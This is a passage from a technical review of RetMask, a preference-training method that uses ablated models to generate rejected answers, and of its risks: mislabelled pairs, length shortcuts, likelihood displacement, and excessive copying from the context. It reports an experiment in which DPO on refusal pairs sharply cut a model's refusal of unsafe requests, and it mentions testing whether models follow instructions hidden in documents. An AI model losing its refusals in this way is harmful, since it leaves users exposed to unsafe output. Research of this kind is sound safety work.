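Choosing better heads might make the chosen and rejected answers differ more clearly, but RetMask would still label each answer by the model that wrote it. Some risks of this approach already appear in published examples and scores. Others follow from experiments on ordinary preference data or from the mathematics of DPO, and nobody has reported testing for them in a model trained on ablated answers.

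### Wrong answers labelled as chosen

One of Ma and Okazaki's examples is a question about routing tables. The intact model wrongly picks B, which says that one table, the RIB, mirrors another, the FIB. The ablated model picks D, then writes that the correct answer isn't listed, and finally offers a modified B in which the router fills the RIB from the FIB, the reverse of what routers do. Training on this pair can't teach the model the right answer, because it only favours a consistent wrong answer over an inconsistent one.

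Ma and Okazaki don't report how accurate either set of answers is, so the frequency of such pairs is unknown. Wu and colleagues' GSM8K scores for Mistral allow a rough estimate. The intact model scored 45.1%, and the model with 50 retrieval heads masked scored 22.1%. In pairs made from these two models, the chosen answer would be wrong 55% of the time. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the chosen answer would be wrong and the rejected one right in 12% of pairs. The true share is probably lower, because both models tend to solve the same easy problems. However much their mistakes overlap, correctly ordered pairs would outnumber reversed ones by 23 percentage points, the difference between the two accuracies.

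The labels favour correct answers on average if ablation lowers accuracy, but it doesn't always. On MemoTrap, where the instruction conflicts with a memorised phrase, Llama-3-8B did better with 60 retrieval heads masked than intact. Pairs built from prompts like these would, on balance, teach the model to prefer wrong answers.

Some chosen answers are therefore wrong, but nobody has measured the harm they cause. For mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically and drop pairs in which the chosen answer is wrong. Checking answers to chat prompts would require a judge, which RetMask is meant to avoid, but judging a small sample would be enough to estimate the error rate.

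### Damage beyond the target

An ablated model's answers can also differ from the intact model's in format, repetition and length, partly because the heads that copy names also carry numbers through a calculation. Training may teach the model to avoid these differences instead of retrieval errors.

Differences in answer length alone can lower the training loss, because DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose training makes every token 0.1% less likely. The log-probability of a 500-token answer falls by 0.5 and that of a 2,000-token answer by 2. If the longer answer is the rejected one, the loss improves even though the model has learned nothing about the content. Masking made Qwen3's answers longer on the Guru problems. For the main datasets, Ma and Okazaki give only one average length each, which doesn't show whether the rejected answers are longer than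 the chosen ones.

Even a useful rejected answer consists mostly of acceptable text. In the Chengdu example, the ablated model gets the street number and district right, but DPO lowers the probability of the whole answer. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit this side effect. For each token in a rejected answer, it computes the direction of parameter change that would make the token more likely. If that direction matches the one that favours chosen answers, it reduces the penalty on the token.

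They trained an Olmo-3 model on about 209,000 ordinary preference pairs and averaged the scores from three runs on 11 benchmarks. The weighting raised the average score from 41.0 with standard DPO to 42.0. The gap was much larger at lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.002$, standard DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.8. Random weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from smaller penalties. Computing the weights took 63 GPU hours, more than the 40 needed for a training run.

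Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, use a rule that takes less compute. They leave the most common token types out of the DPO score but keep them in the text that the model reads. In one set of human preference data, 69 common types made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the overlap between the two answers in a pair. These types include punctuation, Markdown symbols and line breaks, so the same rule would stop DPO from directly penalising many formatting differences in ablated answers. It would also discard some of the evidence that the ablated model has stopped following a required format. Neither group tested its method on ablation pairs.

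Another complication is self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated one. Suppose a retrieval head adds 4 points to a model's score for the correct name and a backup head adds 1. If the backup head's contribution rises to 3 when the retrieval head is ablated, the total falls from 5 to 3, so the answers reflect a loss of 2 points even though the retrieval head normally contributes 4. Lin and colleagues observed this kind of compensation in Llama. The rejected answers also depend on what the backup heads copy, so training against those answers could conceivably weaken the backup heads.

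The one sign of harm outside retrieval is in the corrected Olmo-3 runs, where the Instruct model's MATH-500 score fell from 0.87 to 0.83 after RetMask training, a loss of about 20 of the 500 problems. Chance could explain the drop, which is about 1.8 standard errors if the mistakes before and after training are unrelated. The other three models lost at most one point on this test. Even if the drop is real, ablation may not be the cause, because *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which ordinary DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. The cause remains unclear without control runs on these benchmarks.

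### Rejected answers that are too easy

Ma and Okazaki switched from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 3-billion-parameter version for their smaller-model control because training with the first was unstable. They don't describe the instability or suggest a cause, but there is a plausible one in research on DPO.

At the start of training, every pair has the same weight, including pairs whose rejected answer the model would almost never write. A gradient step that makes an unlikely token even less likely also raises the logits (raw scores) of all the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. The table shows how one such step, of size 1, affects four possible next tokens.

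| Token | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.448 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.358 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.193 |
| D | 0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 |

Training against D, which the model hardly ever writes, also makes B and C less likely and moves their probability to A. Ren and Sutherland (2024) identified this squeezing effect, according to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a different optimiser to remedy it. Training against A, a mistake the model often makes, instead shifts probability towards the alternatives.

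In DPO, the step in favour of the chosen answer cancels this side effect as long as both answers continue the same text. After they diverge, each step acts in its own context, so the step for the chosen answer no longer cancels it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the squeezing effect to explain why DPO often works better on answers that the model has just written, which it is likely to write again. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds that squeezing in models that process images comes from "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already ranks far below the chosen ones.

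An ablated copy should produce fewer easy negatives than an unrelated small model, because it shares nearly all of its weights with the model in training. But the intact model may still assign very low probability to the words where the copy goes wrong. Developers can check this with almost no extra compute, since DPO already computes the reference policy's probability for each rejected answer. They could then drop the least likely answers or ablate fewer heads. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* suggests training the model on the rejected answers before DPO to make them less unlikely. That doesn't seem worthwhile with ablation pairs, because it would teach the model the errors first.

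### Chosen answers that become less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. A small training step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

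$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \lVert g_l\rVert^2$$

The chosen answer becomes less likely whenever $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is larger. With $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, for example, the changes are $-1$ for the chosen answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The loss still falls because the rejected answer loses more probability.

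In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the fall in the chosen answers' probability "likelihood displacement". They produced it even with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely. The tokens "No" and "Never" have similar internal representations, so training the model away from "Never" also moved it away from "No".

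For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's last internal vectors over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

This score is the first of the two gradient expressions with its sign reversed and internal vectors in place of gradients. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of differing words didn't predict this drop. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one, which is another reason to check the lengths of ablated answers.

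Displacement can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but it was harmful in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers to unsafe requests, with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

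Ablation pairs may be prone to displacement because a precise ablation changes only a few details, leaving the two answers similar. Smaller differences isolate the effect of the missing component more clearly, but they may also make displacement more likely. RetMask samples its answers separately, which adds differences in wording and may reduce the risk. Ma and Okazaki don't report how the probabilities of the chosen answers changed.

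Some fall is unavoidable in RetMask. Its chosen answers are samples from the reference policy, and for fresh samples drawn directly from the model's probabilities

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so any change to the model lowers the average log-probability of its old answers. The size of the drop shows how much the model has changed, but not whether it has improved, so developers also have to read the new answers to see which ones have become more likely.

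### Remedies for displacement

Filtering by CHES score to keep 5% of RetMask's Llama pairs would leave about 14,700. Ma and Okazaki trained Llama on a subset of about 10,000 pairs to match the size of the dataset for LongReward, a method that uses an AI judge. Training on this subset raised the average HELMET score over the five lengths by 0.7 points, compared with 1.95 for the full set. A careful selection might do better than a random one, but developers would probably need to generate many more pairs.

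Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers is a common alternative. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) finds that in its setup this loss largely keeps the probability of the chosen answers from falling. It also worked in the refusal experiment, though less well than filtering. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings the supervised loss pushes up the chosen answer's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. This is a particular concern for RetMask because supervised training on the chosen answers alone lowered Llama's HELMET score by as much as 9 points.

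Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected answer can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, however unlikely the trained model makes that answer. Once it reaches that floor, only making the chosen answer more likely can reduce the loss further. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability if every step lowers the loss. With their recommended $\lambda = 0.5$, it keeps at least half. The guarantee doesn't cover training on many pairs that share parameters.

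A test of Bounded-DPO trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of a preference dataset for 100 epochs. Standard DPO lowered the probabilities of both answers, while Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the chosen answer and lowered that of the rejected one. With normal training, the model scored 27.2 on IFEval with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.3 and 72.7, respectively. Each result comes from one run. Gains of this size may not replicate, because Li (2026), cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, compared 20 variants of DPO and found none that reliably beat the original.

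Removing the penalty on rejected answers altogether would make RetMask largely ineffective, because its chosen answers alone teach the model almost nothing. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also suggests that this penalty may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised training.

### Too much reliance on the context

If RetMask strengthens copying, the trained model may copy text it should ignore. In theory, the objective can also reward incorrect copying. Ma and Okazaki don't test what happens when a document contradicts something the model knows.

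The closest evidence is that Gema and colleagues raised Llama-3-8B's score on the NQ-Swap benchmark by subtracting the masked copy's predictions. NQ-Swap counts the false answer in the document as correct, so the higher score means the model repeated a false statement more often. That is desirable when a user wants to know what the document says rather than what is true. RHIO's faithfulness scores don't distinguish these cases either, since a sentence copied from a false document still counts as supported.

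Over-reliance on the context is a possible risk of this training, but researchers have observed something like it only in decoding. A direct test would take questions that the model answers correctly without documents, add a document containing the right answer, a plausible wrong answer or nothing relevant, and count how often the model changes its answer. Comparing the counts before and after training, and with a run that ablates random heads in the copy, would show whether ablating the copy's retrieval heads makes the trained model more likely to accept wrong answers from documents. A similar test could measure whether the model more often follows instructions hidden in a document.

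### Stale pairs and repeated rounds

RetMask generates all its pairs before training begins. As the model changes, the chosen answers become less typical of what it would write, and the rejected answers become even less likely. The rejected answers therefore become more like the easy negatives that cause squeezing. RetMask uses a low learning rate, so this change is probably small within one pass through the data.

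Training on the same pairs for several epochs is riskier than training on them once. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual chosen answers through four epochs of DPO. Of the answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. The share was 4.21% with a modified loss that holds an answer more tightly to the reference policy as its probability falls. Park and colleagues trained on their pairs of boxes for four epochs, but they don't report the probabilities of the chosen boxes.

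Developers could instead generate new pairs from the trained model, ablate its heads again and start another round. This would keep the pairs fresh, but neither Ma and Okazaki nor Park and colleagues report trying it, and in theory each round adds to the overshoot. Suppose that the ablated copy keeps giving the same answers, with distribution $Q$, and that every round reaches its optimum. If one round multiplies the intact model's distribution $P$ by $(P/Q)^w$, then $k$ rounds multiply it by

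$$\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{(1+w)^k-1}$$

With $w = 1$, the exponent is 1 after the first round, 3 after the second and 7 after the third. In the earlier example with four possible answers, copying from the wrong passage would overtake correct copying in the third round. Real training stops far short of these optima, but the formula is still a reason to test the model after every round. Wrong chosen answers could also carry over from one round to the next. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which heavy use of a model's own new answers made training unstable.

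### Safety behaviour

Ma and Okazaki report no safety tests. They filtered toxic content from their data but warn that some may remain. They recommend standard safety training before anyone deploys a model trained with RetMask.

Training could make the model refuse unsafe requests more or less often. If one model refuses an unsafe request and the other complies, training on the pair reinforces whichever the intact model did. If both refuse, the pair resembles those that led Llama-3 to stop refusing in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Their training set consisted entirely of unsafe requests, whereas everyday chat prompts should contain few, so any effect in RetMask would probably be weaker.

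Later safety training may not repair the damage. Razin and colleagues gave a model that already refused most unsafe requests further safety training, which made it less safe. Developers should therefore measure refusals before RetMask, after it and after any later safety training. The tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, since a model can also become too ready to refuse.

### A protocol for checking

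A developer who wants to try this kind of training could test for most of these problems with a few additions to the experiment.

1. **Check a sample for correctness.** Have someone judge about 200 random pairs and record whether each answer is right, wrong or a refusal. A sample of this size estimates the share of wrong chosen answers to within about 7 percentage points.
2. **Match the lengths.** Compare the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, and remove pairs until the two distributions are similar. Then try to guess which model wrote each answer from its length, formatting and repetition alone. If that works well, the model can learn the same shortcuts.
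3. **Build a random-head control.** Ablate the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, and apply the same filters and training settings.
4. **Train with several seeds.** Three runs with the target heads ablated and three with random heads would take at most 576 GPU hours, if each run uses four H100 GPUs for a day as some of Ma and Okazaki's did. Choose new random heads for each control run.
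5. **Watch the probabilities.** Record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers on prompts outside the training data. If the chosen answers lose much more probability than in the control runs, read what the model now writes instead.
6. **Test other skills.** Include mathematics, programming, general knowledge, misleading documents and unsafe requests, and run the same tests on the controls. Decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then use an equivalence test to check whether the true loss is smaller than that. A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish this, especially with few runs. Manzoni (2026), also cited in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used eight seeds for an equivalence test of whether fine-tuning had preserved a model's abilities.
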